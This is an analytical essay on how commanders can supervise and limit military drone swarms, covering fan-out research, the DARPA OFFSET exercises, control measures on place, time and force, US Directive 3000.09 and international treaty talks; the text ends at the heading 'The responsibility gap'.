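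*C2 by Design* (Alberts, Conley and colleagues, 2015) quotes Nelson's instruction for when captains could not see or understand his signals. A captain who laid his ship alongside an enemy's could not "do very wrong". This rule for a lost link was short enough for everyone to remember.

Trafalgar is weak evidence for self-synchronisation in general. Its advocates chose the example, and better gunnery and seamanship could explain much of the result. The battle also began with a central plan that gave each ship a place in the attack. The captains coordinated among themselves only after the lines met, mostly by reacting to what they could see.

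Nelson's rule would also work badly in the strait. Two British ships attacking one enemy were more effective than one, so captains did little harm by choosing the same target. If all four groups of aircraft responded to a lost link by following the boat nearest the shipping lane, they would all follow the same boat. A better rule, just as short, would divide the work in advance by having each group follow the nearest boat in its own sector.

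Alberts, Conley and colleagues also describe a case in which the second condition failed. In August 1914, German commanders at the Battle of the Frontiers kept using a method of command that had worked well before. It relied on a level of shared awareness that their armies did not achieve as the battle developed. Other factors contributed, but this may have helped the French and British escape defeat. Commanders of machines could make a similar mistake by assuming that every group has the latest tracks because the network was designed to deliver them.

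### Experiments with hierarchies and flat networks

Controlled comparisons are easier in a laboratory than at sea, and many use ELICIT, a computer game in which 17 players try to work out who will carry out a fictional terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. *Hypothesis Testing of Edge Organizations* (Leweling and Nissen, 2007) describes a version with 68 clues. Each player receives two clues at the start, one after five minutes and one after ten, and nobody can solve the puzzle alone. Players may not talk, but they can send clues to each other or post them on four shared screens, one for each question.

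In the hierarchy, an overall leader directed four teams, each of which had its own leader and was responsible for one question. Players could use only their own team's screen, while the overall leader could use all four. The flat network, which Leweling and Nissen call an edge organisation, had no appointed leaders, and everyone could use every screen. The 68 participants, mostly graduate students with military or government experience, formed four groups that played four times each.

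The flat network did better on certain measures and in certain conditions. Both kinds of group improved at the same rate with practice, but the flat groups' results varied more. Groups that changed from a hierarchy to a flat network did as well as before or better, while those that changed the other way did worse at first and then recovered.

*N2C2M2 Validation using abELICIT* (Manso, 2012) summarises 26 games, half played by hierarchies and half by flat networks, in which the flat networks were more accurate, faster and more efficient. The absence of a boss may have little to do with this, since the hierarchy also kept most players from seeing three of the four screens. A hierarchy in which everyone could see all four might have done much better.

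Manso later compared five arrangements in 18 more games with people, and the results point to the same conclusion. A collaborative form with the same links between players as the flat network had the best overall results. It was more accurate and faster than the flat network, which took the most effort of the five. But each arrangement averaged fewer than four games, so these rankings could easily change in a larger experiment.

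Manso then replaced the players with software agents. The arrangement that needed the least effort relative to its results was a centralised one, in which the agents sent all the necessary information to a single coordinator that solved the puzzle. Human teams organised that way had ranked fourth out of five for accuracy, so experiments with people may underestimate what a central computer can do.

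The detailed scores also show where each arrangement was vulnerable. The central arrangement scored a perfect 1 in 18 of its 27 runs and 0.91 in the nine with a low-performing coordinator. The quality of the other agents made no difference. The flat network scored a perfect 1 in 21 of its 27 runs. In the other six, all 12 ordinary team members were low performers, and the score fell as low as 0.66. A force with one excellent computer and many simple machines would therefore have more reason to centralise than one whose machines were all fairly capable.

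As Manso points out, sending everything to one coordinator only works if the coordinator can collect and process all the information in time. ELICIT makes this fairly easy because the puzzle has a known answer, the clues never go out of date, and the players' decisions don't change the situation. The delay that determined the winner in the two-group model therefore hardly matters in ELICIT.

Hierarchy can also help when the task is to search for a good option rather than to assemble clues. Emory Business' *Decoding Hierarchies in Business* (2024) describes a simulation in which hierarchical teams found a good-enough solution sooner, although not necessarily the best one. All the agents were equally capable and none could give orders, so the hierarchy affected only who influenced whose beliefs. A team that keeps comparing possibilities may find a better option but takes longer to settle. If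 the four groups need any sensible division of the strait within seconds, the quick answer is probably more useful. With an hour to prepare, they could look for a better one.

### What swarms have delegated so far

Drones that move together in large numbers may decide very little themselves. An external computer commanded all 1,218 drones in Intel's light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics. UNIDIR also mentions a display in which drones landed automatically if they fell out of step with the group. Each drone made that safety decision itself, but the drones didn't have to divide up any work.

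Military tests have delegated more. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from an aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. None existed, because the drones worked out their own paths in flight. The planners had to learn to approve a "box" of airspace instead, which limited the set of permitted actions without prescribing one.

CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, kept a person more closely involved. Its aircraft recommended actions to a human supervisor, who could approve them, reject them or tell the group to collect more data. The programme's manager did not consider it a swarm. UNIDIR compares it to a basketball team, in which skilled players share a plan and need few words to carry it out.

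All of these were tests or displays, and so was the Pentagon's Swarm Forge experiment of January 2026. Its attack on simulated tanks shows that machines can carry out a strike together when unopposed, but not that they could do so against an enemy who jams their links or shoots down the leader.

Ukraine has far more experience of using drones in combat, and Hill (2026), in *Nato must figure out how to command and exploit UAS teams*, reports that Martin Carr, founder and director of AVR, sees its integration of uncrewed aircraft as a model for NATO forces. But an army can integrate drones effectively while people still make most of the decisions. Ten drones that attack a position together may have divided the targets among themselves, followed a plan from a central computer, or been flown by ten pilots talking by radio.

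These possibilities look much the same from the ground, and UNIDIR warns that even specialists find it hard to tell them apart without knowing the algorithms. A buyer or an exercise director could learn more by removing one aircraft mid-mission. If the others detect the loss and take over the boat it was watching, they are coordinating. If the boat goes unwatched until a person intervenes, the operator is still coordinating them.

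## How many machines one person can supervise

Groups that coordinate well among themselves still take up some of their commander's attention, because the commander has to give them orders, notice when an order no longer fits, and step in when something goes wrong. The form of the order partly determines how often the commander must do these things and how long each one takes.

### Neglect time and fan-out

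A robot left alone tends to become less useful as time passes, because it meets an obstacle or runs out of instructions. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the period during which it still works acceptably its neglect time. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again, which includes finding out what is wrong and deciding what to do. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can keep working:

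fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The same arithmetic applies to groups. Suppose each group in the strait can work for 120 seconds unattended and each instruction takes the commander 20 seconds. After instructing one group, the commander has time to instruct six others before the first needs attention again, so one commander can supervise at most seven groups.

This assumes that the commander turns to each group the moment it needs help. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) point out that a group may have to wait because the commander is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. They add this waiting time to the interaction time before dividing. With 20 seconds of waiting per instruction, the limit drops to 120 ÷ 40 + 1, or four groups, which is the number in the strait.

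Cummings and Mitchell studied people who each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Including waiting time lowered the predicted limit by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice problems. It still lowered the limit by 36% when the aircraft were so automated that people only had to handle exceptions. Cummings and Mitchell also cite evidence that performance drops markedly once people are busy more than 70% of the time. A commander with seven groups would be busy all the time, so staying below 70% would again mean supervising no more than four.

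These are upper limits rather than forecasts, and they vary with the task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Dan Olsen and Bart Wood found little benefit beyond about eight robots in a simulated search, but that some other tasks showed no plateau. In a search-and-rescue experiment described in *Plan or not* (2014), letting the robot plan raised fan-out from 1.66 to 2.30.

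### What a broader order costs

A broader order usually lengthens neglect time, because the group can deal with more of what happens. But the commander may take longer to write the order, to check how the software has interpreted it, and to catch up later with what the group has done. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. The robot might work alone for a long time, but each instruction could take so long to compose that the operator had less free time than before.

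The table adds two broad orders to the earlier example, with invented but plausible times.

| Order | Time unattended | Attention per order | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 120 s | 20 s | 7 groups |
| Narrow, with 20 s of waiting | 120 s | 40 s | 4 groups |
| Broad, composed on the spot | 600 s | 120 s | 6 groups |
| Broad, prepared as a play | 600 s | 30 s | 21 groups |

The broad order composed on the spot lets a group run unattended five times as long but takes six times as much of the commander's attention, so the commander can supervise one fewer group. Most of the difference in how many groups the commander can supervise comes from preparing the order before the mission.

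Fan-out doesn't measure how well the work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich note that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. The commander's trust also matters, because people who distrust a robot intervene sooner. The formula also assumes that groups are independent. A mission order addressed to all four groups saves the commander three instructions, but if the boats suddenly scatter, all four groups may need help at once.

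A recent experiment suggests that a good set of plays can help one person control a group. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) had 24 people use a virtual sheepdog to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen within 90 seconds. With a joystick, they penned about 10 on average. With buttons for circling left or right, driving the flock forward and stopping, they penned about 20, and their average workload rating fell from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale. But 10 participants still preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested a mixture of the two. The buttons worked well largely because the designers had built knowledge of herding into them, such as where to stand behind a flock, and a badly designed play might pen no animals even though it saved as much steering.

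People sometimes adopt broader methods of control without being asked. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) describes one experiment in which 23 people controlled three robots that had to reach a series of goals. When steering each robot in turn became too demanding, people spread the robots out and sent the nearest one to each new goal.

### The OFFSET field exercises

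The strongest field evidence comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns at US Army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude emphatically that one person can.

Their commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the vehicles on a three-dimensional map. For a job such as inspecting a building, the commander could pick particular vehicles, name a labelled group or let a central program choose. The commander could also launch a large part of a plan the team had prepared with a single signal. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing this to a quarterback selecting a play and making minor adjustments.

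At the final exercise, in November 2021, two commanders mostly took turns commanding. Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds over 12 shifts, using measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. About 3% of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) indicated overload. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the team was struggling with a failing communications network.

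The commanders found it easy to launch prepared plans, although doing so made them anxious. Picking individual vehicles was tedious and error-prone. On one shift, a commander had to select only simulated drones from a launch area that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. These accounts support distinguishing a broad order prepared in advance from one that somebody has to assemble vehicle by vehicle.

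The 3% figure is limited evidence that overload is rare. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used average values for visual workload from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. Long shifts also included quiet periods, which lowered the overall figure. During the first 35 minutes of a shift with important visitors watching, when the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, 16% of the estimates indicated overload.

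On the visitors' day the team had 91 real vehicles ready, and the commander deployed 74 of them in those first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The largest shift had 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones, but two commanders divided the area between them and deployed 110.

Other people changed batteries, watched for hazards and ran the central program. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by an OFFSET team, lists five roles, including a commander, an operator and a "swarm health engineer". In OFFSET, "one person" therefore means one person giving the vehicles orders with the support of a crew.

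Launch space was a limit as well as attention. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), engineers designed the system for up to 250 vehicles per operator, but DARPA deliberately kept the launch area small. Vehicles blocked each other as they set off, and on the visitors' day the commander became overloaded, partly from trying to clear the jams.

### Less work, less awareness

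Delegating more usually makes a supervisor's job easier, but it can also reduce situation awareness (knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next). *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018), a review of the research, cites a study by Matthew Gombolay and colleagues in which people preferred highly autonomous robot teammates but knew less about the team's actions as autonomy increased. Supervisors with too little to do can become observers, who are much worse at correcting failures.

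Goodrich and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem. Sixteen people guided a simulated robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. They sometimes steered it directly and sometimes gave it a series of points to visit. The robot occasionally got stuck. People took significantly longer to notice this when the robot was following points, but a sound and a flashing icon eliminated the difference.

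An alert like that is easy to add, and every group in the strait should have one, but it only works for faults the software can recognise. If a group followed the wrong boat without getting stuck, no alarm would sound.

Awareness may also suffer when the number of machines changes, as when a group drops off the commander's screen and then comes back. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones and asked for the colour of one that had vanished. After a small decrease in the number of drones, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same. After a jump of eight or more drones, they were less accurate. The effects of small changes were modest, and software could spot a missing drone. But the results suggest that six aircraft reappearing at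 once could distract a commander when those aircraft most need a new order.

### When to leave a swarm alone

Fan-out is calculated on the assumption that machines do worse the longer a commander ignores them. A swarm may improve for a while when ignored, because its members need time to adjust to one another after an order. Researchers call this neglect benevolence. Intervening before the swarm has settled can make it perform worse than waiting would.

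For example, the four group leaders linked in a line needed 15 exchanges to come close to agreeing, which would take half a minute at two seconds per exchange. A commander who makes them start again every 20 seconds will never see them agree, and may wrongly conclude that they can't.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues had 21 people steer 40 simulated robots in a search for targets. Each new command introduced errors because every robot misjudged the new heading by a different amount. The robots then corrected themselves by averaging their headings with those of their neighbours. Each person searched under three conditions: no delay, a ten-second delay in each direction, and the same delay plus a display that predicted the robots' positions.

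| Condition | Commands given | Connectivity (λ₂) | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay, with predicted positions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The delay made people give fewer commands, which kept the swarm better connected, but they also found fewer targets. With the predictive display, they found nearly as many targets as they had without a delay and used about a third fewer commands. The experiment is good evidence that frequent commands break up a swarm, but weaker evidence that waiting longer between commands improves the search.

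The theoretical support for this effect is stronger. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that the effect exists in a class of linear systems and showed how to calculate the best time to intervene. The researchers think people are poor at judging that time without help. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to approximate it, and that displays showing how far the swarm has settled can help.

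Senior commanders need similar restraint under selective control. Neglect benevolence makes that harder, because a swarm that is still reorganising looks disorderly, which tempts commanders to interfere. If the groups in the strait need 30 seconds to settle and can work unattended for 120, the commander should normally wait until they have settled, then make any corrections before the 120 seconds are up. A group heading for a neighbouring state's waters is an exception, since it will do harm before it settles.

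### One person and hundreds of machines

Whether one person can command hundreds of machines depends on what commanding them includes. OFFSET showed that a well-trained person with a prepared plan can issue orders to about a hundred vehicles. Sending one signal takes about the same effort however many vehicles there are, and the software that the Pentagon wants from its Orchestrator challenge could make issuing orders even easier.

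Understanding what happens next is much harder. Looking at each of 100 vehicles for five seconds takes more than eight minutes, and OFFSET's drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. A commander therefore has to rely on summaries. On the visitors' day, the longest overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds and came while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, disabled or in need of new batteries. On another occasion, position reports fell at least half a minute behind, but the team kept assigning tasks. "We were flying blind," one commander said. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) argues that the central ethical question about such systems is whether people can understand events and respond meaningfully, rather than whether they formally stay in control.

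The ability to stop the machines has the weakest support. On 17 November 2021, in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour, an OFFSET commander launched a plan with one signal at 13:31. Almost immediately, drones of one older model began falling. The commander's display was not receiving position reports, and until that was fixed the commander could not issue new orders, even as colleagues asked for a recall. The first attempt to recall the remaining drones of that model came at 13:37. No enemy was jamming the network, yet starting the recall took about six minutes, and a fight at machine speed could be over long before then.

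A recall also reaches only vehicles in contact. OFFSET's robots lost their link whenever they entered a building, and a group in the strait could lose its link at any time. The commander can stop a group that has lost its link only if the order already includes a stopping point, such as a time by which the group must turn back.

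## Limits on place, time and force, and who answers for the result

A stopping point is one of several control measures a commander can write into a broad order. Others limit where a group may go, what it may shoot at and how often it may shoot. Like the 18-kilometre limit on a pursuit, they rule out some actions and let the group choose among the rest.

The limits matter more when a force can shoot. Suppose each aircraft in the strait now carries two small missiles to use against interceptor drones. Group 2 then has 12 missiles, and a mistake that used to lose a boat could kill someone.

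### Place and time

A boundary keeps a group out of places where its presence would do harm, even if it uses no weapons. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives the example of uncrewed underwater vehicles that stray into another state's waters or damage a protected reef.

A group can keep within a boundary only as accurately as it knows its own position. An enemy can jam satellite navigation or imitate its signals, and an aircraft that falls back on its motion sensors becomes less certain of its position every minute. If the error grows by up to 100 metres a minute, a safety margin of 3 kilometres is enough for half an hour. The order can require the group to stay farther inside the boundary as its uncertainty grows. But that doesn't help if an aircraft accepts a false signal as genuine, because its estimated uncertainty will stay low while its calculated position is wrong.

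A time limit stops a group from using a permission after the reasons for it have lapsed. Suppose that at 07:00 the commander allows shooting in sector 2 because there are no civilian vessels for debris to hit. The nearest ferry is 10 kilometres outside the sector and, at 20 knots, could arrive in about 16 minutes. A permission that expires at 07:15 ends before then, while one that lasts until 08:00 relies on the group to notice the ferry. The calculation fails if the commander doesn't know about a closer vessel.

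Time matters more than it may seem, because the area a moving object could be in grows with the square of the time since it was last seen. Five minutes after the last sighting, a boat that can do 30 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 67 square kilometres. After 20 minutes, the area is about 1,080 square kilometres, 16 times as large.

Time limits can also expire at a bad moment, such as halfway through an attack on the group. The order should cover this case, since "stop shooting" and "finish what you have started" are both reasonable readings of a deadline.

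### Targets, shots and weapons status

A limit on target type restricts shooting to certain kinds of object, which in the strait would be uncrewed interceptors. It protects boats and crewed aircraft as long as the software can tell them from interceptors. Suppose the software recognises 99% of interceptors and mistakes 1% of harmless flying objects, such as gulls and hobby drones, for interceptors. If there are 200 harmless objects for every interceptor, about two in three alarms will be false. In a test with equal numbers of each, only 1% would be false. A commander therefore needs to know the likely mix of objects in the area as well as the software's test results.

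An attack may be unlawful even if the software has identified the target correctly. For example, the software may correctly identify a patrol boat but have no way to recognise that its crew has surrendered.

A limit on the number of shots contains the damage when another safeguard has failed. If a fault made Group 2 repeatedly mistake other objects for interceptors, a limit of two shots would cap its mistaken shots at two instead of 12. The commander has to divide any limit for the whole force among the groups in advance, because groups that are out of contact cannot keep a common count. The main weakness is that an enemy can use up the allowance with cheap decoys and then send the real interceptors.

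Air defence units use a short code for how freely they may fire. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may also fire at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. An unidentified drone is therefore a permitted target under "free" but not under "tight". All three statuses depend on identification. A unit that loses contact keeps its last status unless the order includes an expiry time.

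The exception for self-defence can override even the strictest status. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile heading for the battery, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence. The system's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, and the crew had only a limited picture of the air traffic because the battery's own communications equipment was still in transit. A limit on the number of shots would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew were already mistaken when they fired the first one.

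The commander in the strait also has to decide whether "self-defence" should cover a machine with nobody on board. If shooting down the wrong aircraft would be much worse than losing one of the 24, the order should remove the exception.

### Reports and lost links

A reporting trigger is an event that the group must tell the commander about, such as a boat turning towards the lane, so that the commander doesn't have to watch everything. Devitt describes a similar arrangement on the Ocius Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that condenses uneventful stretches of its voyage and switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for instance to avoid a collision. Triggers fail when the software doesn't recognise the event, or when they produce so many reports that the commander stops reading them. The order also needs to specify whether the group may keep working while it waits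 for an answer, which the Pentagon's sample command about Line Bravo left open.

A group that loses contact can carry on, wait or go home, and an enemy can exploit any of these responses. If it carries on, nobody can correct it. If it circles and waits, it burns fuel and becomes an easy target. If it goes home, the enemy can clear the strait by jamming the link. A rule with several stages is usually better, provided that the first stage lasts longer than the ordinary gaps in the link, so that the group does not change its behaviour every time it briefly loses the signal.

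With all these measures, the order to Group 2 at 07:00 might read:

> Until 08:00, track every boat in sector 2 that could reach the shipping lane. Keep at least 3 kilometres from the neighbouring state's waters, and farther if you are unsure of your position. Ditch an aircraft rather than enter those waters. Until 07:15, you may shoot at uncrewed interceptors that you have identified as hostile, at most twice. After that, do not shoot, even in self-defence, unless I renew this permission. Report every shot and every boat that turns for the lane. Keep working while you wait for a reply. If you hear nothing for 2 minutes, keep tracking but do not shoot. If you hear nothing for 20 minutes, return and land.

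The sentence about ditching settles a conflict between two limits. Without it, an aircraft low on fuel might take a short cut home through foreign waters. Under the last paragraph, an enemy can disarm Group 2 by jamming it for two minutes. That may be acceptable when only uncrewed aircraft are at risk, but probably not if the group is protecting a ship with a crew.

Limits on place and time can fail together because satellite navigation often supplies a machine with both its position and the time. One false signal could therefore move the boundary and extend the permission to shoot. An independent clock on each aircraft would give it a separate source of time.

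### The American directive

US policy already requires weapons that can operate within limits of this kind. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the Pentagon's main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that version on 25 January 2023. The new version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

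Under the directive, testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame, geographic area and other relevant constraints consistent with what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or request further input from the operator. Group 2 can't request input when it is out of contact, so it would have to end the engagement.

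Another provision covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon is on an uncrewed craft and loses contact, it must not begin to select targets itself. This rule doesn't cover Group 2's missiles, because the group chooses which interceptor to shoot at and so operates an autonomous weapon. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against other machines under an operator's supervision are exempt, but it's doubtful whether anyone supervises a group that has lost contact.

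Most of these provisions concern how engineers build and test weapons and how officials approve them. The officer who writes the order has more general duties to take appropriate care and to comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and accountability problems of autonomous weapons, and found that the 2023 version did not radically change the 2012 policy.

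The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. The version of 25 January 2023 remains in force until a new one replaces it.

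The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people's ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. By that definition, Group 2 stops being controllable whenever it loses its link. The update could resolve this by accepting limits set in advance as a form of control, or it could leave officers to guess whether such limits count.

Changing the definitions would also matter. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. An orchestrator that turned "protect the convoy" into a list of targets might then need the same review as a missile. People use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably, so an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues for tighter definitions, though not a complete overhaul.

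### The Red Cross, Geneva and Shenzhen

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants many of the same limits in a binding treaty. In March, the ICRC (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and on those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on the type of target and on the duration, scale and area of operation. They could operate only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. People would have to supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time, or the weapons would have to destroy or neutralise themselves where necessary.

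The order to Group 2 meets some of these conditions. It restricts targets, time, area and the number of shots, and it permits shooting only when no civilian vessels are present. It is weakest on supervision, because the group may keep shooting for up to two minutes after it last heard from the commander.

States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts produced a draft that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others, an approach that the ICRC (2026) describes as widely supported. The experts now refer to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control".

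The convention's Seventh Review Conference could have started treaty negotiations based on the draft. It was due to run from 16 to 20 November 2026 (Travers, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, 2026) but ended a day late without a mandate to negotiate. The 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. By one campaign's count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

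Instead, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and states will decide whether it should be binding only when the draft is finished. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. The ICRC's president argued for human control before the UN Security Council on 24 November (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*). For the next two years at least, any new limits on a force like the one in the strait will have to come from national policy or from the commander's own orders.

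The United States and China have put even less in writing. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump afterwards mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to a Voice of America report that month. China's account included a broader phrase, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

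Even in writing, "involved" would be vague. A person is involved if she approves each shot, but also if she signs an order at 07:00 and a machine fires at 07:14. The White House's written account of a November 2024 meeting between Xi and Joe Biden was narrower and clearer, recording that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Deciding before the fight

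If people can't make a decision during a fight, they can sometimes make it beforehand. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, takes this idea from advance care directives, in which patients state what medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. In what Devitt calls an advance control directive, responsible officers would decide, with expert advice and without time pressure, what a machine may do when nobody can decide for it.

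The proposal starts from the limits of human thought. Training can speed up reflexes, and even some ethical reactions, but not careful deliberation. Devitt identifies three situations in which deliberation fails: many machines acting at once, machines acting too fast to follow, and machines acting so slowly that people lose concentration. To help with all three, engineers would use simulation to break a swarm's behaviour into parts that people can understand, slow down a fast engagement so that officers could work through each decision, and speed up a months-long patrol.

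For the strait, officers might watch 100 simulated interceptor attacks in slow motion, some with ferries and gulls, and then write down when a group may scatter, jam or shoot. The document would work like a contract. After an incident, lawyers could examine whether the machine had kept to it and whether the terms were reasonable. Devitt acknowledges that a contract may not explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, and leaves the specific legal and ethical limits for others to set.

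The medical comparison has weaknesses. Patients write directives about their own bodies, while a commander's directive authorises force against other people, who have not consented. Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in 2004 that living wills, a common type of advance directive, had largely failed, partly because people cannot predict what they will want in situations they have never experienced. A doctor at the bedside can also notice that a directive doesn't fit the case, but if an attack on Group 2 differs from all 100 simulations, no one is there to notice.

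These objections don't defeat the proposal, because the alternative at machine speed is usually a set of defaults that programmers chose with less debate. But they suggest that a directive should specify what to do when none of its situations applies. For example, Group 2 could be ordered to scatter without shooting.

### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the idea of meaningful human control, which it defines as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. The paper argues that such supervision conflicts with the purpose of autonomy because it holds autonomous machines to a supervisor's pace. It also argues that supervision relies on communications that an enemy will try to break, and gives up speed that the enemy may keep.

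Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command", which extends mission command to machines. The machine acts on its own initiative within the commander's intent and a set of controls. Devitt had used the same term in 2023 for directives that list permitted actions for foreseen situations, and so resemble detailed orders with many branches. Hepworth and colleagues' version is closer to a mission order and relies much more on the machine's judgment.

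Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can do what mission command requires of subordinates. They compare the principles that several Western militaries have adopted with Bunker's 2020 assessment of machines. The table lists the six principles they focus on and summarizes their reasons.

| Principle | Can a machine meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | A commander can become confident in a machine, but it cannot return that trust |
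| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Machines may share a technical picture, but there is no consensus that this extends to ethical questions |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Intent can bound a machine's actions, but battlefield uncertainty makes it harder to apply |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Simple tasks are clear, while broad missions contain implied tasks |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | In complex situations, a machine is more likely to misinterpret the intent or exceed it |
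| Risk acceptance | Yes | A machine can quantify risks and choose a course of action |

Bunker also answers "yes" for competence. These are one analyst's judgments, not test results, and they predate current language models. The "yes" for risk acceptance seems too generous. Group 2 can calculate a 5% chance of hitting a ferry, but someone else has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. In mission command, accepting a risk also means answering for the outcome, and the group has nothing to lose if it is wrong.

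The table gives the proposal weak support. In it, machines fail the principle of mutual trust, and whether they meet four of the other five principles depends on the context. Thorough testing can partly make up for the lack of trust. But a lieutenant who trusts her commander will also report her mistakes and admit when she doesn't understand an order. Engineers would have to build substitutes for both, such as automatic fault reports and having the machine restate the order before take-off.

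The dispute between control and command is also narrower than the names suggest. Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that definitions of meaningful human control tend to share: trained and well-informed operators, a means of intervening in time, thorough testing for reliability, and a system of accountability. A commander who sends Group 2 out of radio range can have all of these except the means of intervening. Supporters of control also accept some automatic substitutes for intervention, such as self-neutralisation, which the ICRC accepts. The two sides still disagree over whether a person may authorise force that nobody will be able to stop.

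### Intent and the particular attack

Critics of command by intent can point to the law, which requires people who plan or decide on an attack to weigh the harm they expect it to cause civilians against the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. To do that, they need facts about a particular place and time. The order "Protect the convoy" states a purpose but doesn't mention the ferry. A machine could serve that purpose perfectly and still carry out an attack whose harm to civilians no person had considered.

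This concern underlies the limits that the ICRC proposed in 2021. The published version (ICRC, 2022) proposes limits on duration, area and scale partly to allow "human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack".

Defenders of delegation can reply that commanders have always judged some attacks before knowing every detail. An artillery officer who orders a ten-minute barrage doesn't assess each shell, and people in the target area may move while it lasts. If giving that order counts as judging an attack, so might letting Group 2 shoot twice at uncrewed interceptors in the next 15 minutes, over a stretch of sea with no civilian vessels.

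The reply works for that order because its limits keep events close to what the commander considered. It doesn't work for an order to protect all shipping in the strait for a month, during which ferry traffic, fishing fleets and weather will change many times. Control measures therefore matter legally as well as practically, since they determine whether the commander can be said to have judged the attack at all. Hepworth and colleagues include a set of controls in their definition of command. If those controls were as tight as the ones in Group 2's order, many supporters of human control would object to little except the broken link.

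### The responsibility gap

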